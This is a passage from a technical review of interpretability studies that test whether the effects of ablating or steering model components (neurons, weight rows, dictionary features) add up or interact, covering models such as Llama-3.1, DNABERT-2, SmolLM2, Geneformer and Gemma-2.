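Ma and colleagues also tried adding directions to a model instead of removing active features. They took 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B, each from a different layer between 12 and 30. For each of 1,024 combinations, they measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. They used half the combinations for fitting and half for testing.

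| Model | Residual | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Single terms | 0.642 | 0.587 |
| With pair terms | 0.389 | 0.779 |

Single effects predicted much less here than in the ablation experiments, and pairs added much more. The directions act at different layers, so an early one can change the vectors that a later one is added to. Accuracy is also a coarse output, because it changes only when an answer changes.

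Results varied by subject. Pair terms raised the rank correlation from 0.32 to 0.71 in chemistry, but lowered it from 0.51 to 0.42 in law and slightly in economics, engineering and mathematics. Each subject had only 100 questions, so its accuracy moved in steps of one percentage point. Overfitting can explain such declines. If pairs explained nothing, fitting 120 pair terms to 512 runs would raise the residual by about a third, which is more than the 21% rise in law.

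### A fitted model that recovers a known pair

In a small test of recovery, *Structure is not mechanism* checked whether a model fitted to other ablations would find the pair of feed-forward rows in DNABERT-2 described earlier, which have an interaction of +2.01 on the loss (−2.01 in performance).

The set contained ten rows, which form 45 pairs. The researchers measured 118 combinations of two or more rows, using 78 to fit the model, 20 to choose the strength of a penalty on large coefficients, and 20 for testing. These combinations did not include the joint ablation of the known pair, but this pair still had the largest fitted coefficient of the 45. The model with pair terms explained 79% of the variance in the test runs, and a model with only single terms explained 58%. The pair model also had the smaller average error in all 100 random reassignments of the 118 runs.

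This is the clearest case of an indirect method and a joint ablation agreeing on a pair, but that pair was already known to be extreme, and the other 44 coefficients have no published joint ablations to compare with. The components are also rows of a weight matrix in a DNA model, chosen for their unusually large activations. Ablating all of them singly and in pairs would have taken only 56 runs.

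The same experiment suggests that a Hessian might have badly underestimated this pair. When the researchers halved both rows instead of removing them, the interaction was +0.053 on the loss. A purely second-order effect grows with the square of the step size, so dividing 0.053 by the square of one half, as in the step-size check described earlier, predicts 0.21 for full removal. That is about a tenth of the measured 2.01, so most of the effect appears only when the rows are scaled below half their size. The pair still had the largest fitted coefficient at half strength, so a shortcut could have ranked it correctly while getting its size wrong.

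Three rows of one layer in SmolLM2-1.7B, a text model, have interactions that differ in sign. The figures are percentage increases in the loss, and the last column reverses the sign so that higher means better performance.

| Rows | Sum of separate increases | Joint increase | Interaction in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 227 and 161 | 986.1 | 866.6 | +119.5 |
| 227 and 749 | 701.1 | 772.9 | −71.8 |
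| 161 and 749 | 289.4 | 2.1 | +287.3 |

Removing row 161 alone causes an increase of 287%. Removing row 749 alone causes an increase of only 2.2%, but once it is gone, removing row 161 does almost no harm. A mistake in restoring the weights could also produce such a cancellation, so the researchers repeated all the measurements with separate code, which gave the same values. They don't propose a mechanism for the cancellation.

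*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* measured three interactions between an attention head and an MLP in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A shortcut that ranks rows by their individual effects would probably discard row 749, and with it the strongest of the three interactions. The signs would also be hard to guess in advance, since the paper looked for a rule that would predict them and found none.

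### Pairs and triplets in a single-cell model

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* uses dictionary features in Geneformer, a model that reads gene activity in individual cells. The paper ablated 4,065 features of one layer, but only one at a time. Using 20 cells per feature, this took 17.7 hours on a laptop. At the same speed, ablating all 8.3 million pairs of these features would take about four years.

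Joint ablations covered far fewer features. Besides the 20 pairs mentioned earlier, the study tested eight triplets, each in 200 cells. The triplets combined features from layers 0, 5 and 11, mostly from the same biological pathway, and the study measured the activation of target features in layer 17. The ratio of the size of the joint effect to the sum of the sizes of the separate effects was 0.74 for pairs and averaged 0.59 for same-pathway triplets. The joint effect was smaller than the sum in 4,703 of the 5,000 combinations of triplet and target, and larger in seven.

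What the study calls redundancy would be a positive interaction here if all the effects had the same direction, but the ratio does not account for direction. If one ablation raises a target by 1 and another lowers it by 0.5, their joint effect can be exactly the sum, 0.5, and the ratio is still only 0.33.

Effects of opposite sign partly cancel, which lowers the average joint effect even without interaction. If separate effects were purely additive and followed independent normal distributions centred on zero, the average magnitude of the joint effect would be 0.71 of the average sum of separate magnitudes for pairs and 0.58 for triplets. These values are close to the published ones. But under the same assumptions, a quarter of the triplets would have a ratio of exactly 1, and the study classed only 6% as additive, so cancellation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Some real interaction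 could come from chains, because a feature in layer 0 can drive one in layer 5 or 11.

The tests therefore don't establish how common interactions of either sign are in Geneformer. They also combined features chosen by pathway label, and features with related meanings may interact differently from the rest. The signed effects of each ablation on each target would show whether effects cancelled, without new runs.

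### Pairs of neurons that control refusals

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, tested whether the effects of ablating individual MLP neurons add up. They measured the difference between the scores of words that begin a refusal and words that begin a compliant answer. In each of four models, they ablated all 105 pairs of the 15 neurons with the highest importance scores. They divided the size of each interaction by the size of the joint effect, so the published figures have no sign.

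| Model | Same layer | Different layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.064 | 0.259 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.48 (noise) | 0.74 (noise) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 (noise) | 0.89 (noise) |

On Qwen3-4B, interactions averaged 2 to 3% of the joint effect, excluding pairs in which neither neuron had a clearly measurable effect. On Llama, interactions between neurons in different layers were about a quarter of the joint effect. In the other two models, single effects were so small that the ratio was mostly noise. An evaluation of dictionary features could easily have the same problem, since one feature out of thousands usually has a tiny effect. Reporting the interaction alongside the variation between repeated measurements would avoid dividing by a number near zero.

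Liu and colleagues argue that two neurons in the same layer must be exactly additive, because ablating one doesn't change the input to the other. That holds for the layer's own output, but not necessarily for the model's output, because later layers and the final normalisation can combine the two contributions nonlinearly.

In a second test, Liu and colleagues ablated 184 pairs of neurons in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 in Qwen3-4B, all with one neuron in an earlier layer than the other. For each of 16 prompts, they added up the interactions and compared the total with the amount the single effects did not explain. The correlations were 0.20 and 0.18, and they conclude that the interactions are noise rather than a consistent correction. With 16 prompts, though, a measured correlation of 0.20 is compatible with a true value between about −0.33 and 0.63. Adding up the interactions also lets positive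 and negative ones cancel. The test supports using single effects to rank these neurons, but it doesn't show that the interactions within individual pairs are negligible.

Both tests used only neurons with high importance scores, so they say little about redundant ones.

### Changing whole groups of features

Interventions on groups of features can test pair terms on a combination they were not fitted to. Birardi and Paulo divided the features of Gemma-2-2B's attribution graphs into three groups for each kind of question. For a question about a book's author, the groups represented the character named in the prompt, the book and the author. To change the answer, they suppressed the groups for one character and amplified the matching groups for another. They intervened on each group alone and on all three together, and they also report every pair in three of the four subject areas.

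Measured by the share of successful changes, the book and character features interact strongly. Across 90 pairs of characters, changing the book features alone worked for 63.3% and changing the character features alone for 8.9%, but changing both worked for only 15.6%. If the model never names the new author without an intervention, the interaction is 15.6 − 63.3 − 8.9 + 0 = −56.6 percentage points. The sign needs no conversion because swapping "present" and "absent" for both groups doesn't change the result of the four-output formula.

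With the same assumption, the single and pair results give a prediction for all three groups together, which can be compared with the measured rate:

| Question | Sum of single rates (%) | Prediction with pair terms (%) | Measured (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of a book | 82.2 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Capital of a state | 52.2 | 23.1 | 31.5 |
| Founder of a company | 26.6 | 13.6 | 23.5 |

For books, the pair terms turn a useless prediction into an accurate one. They also help for state capitals, though the prediction is still 8 points too low. For companies, they make the prediction worse, because the three groups together do better than the pair terms predict. So even with only three groups, measuring every pair doesn't guarantee that larger combinations will be predictable.

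These are success rates, which must fall between 0 and 100%, so they don't add up as naturally as differences between two scores. Each group contains many features, and the interventions amplified some of them twentyfold, a much larger change than an ablation makes. Testing the same seven combinations with plain ablations and recording score differences would be fairer, and would take only seven runs per prompt.
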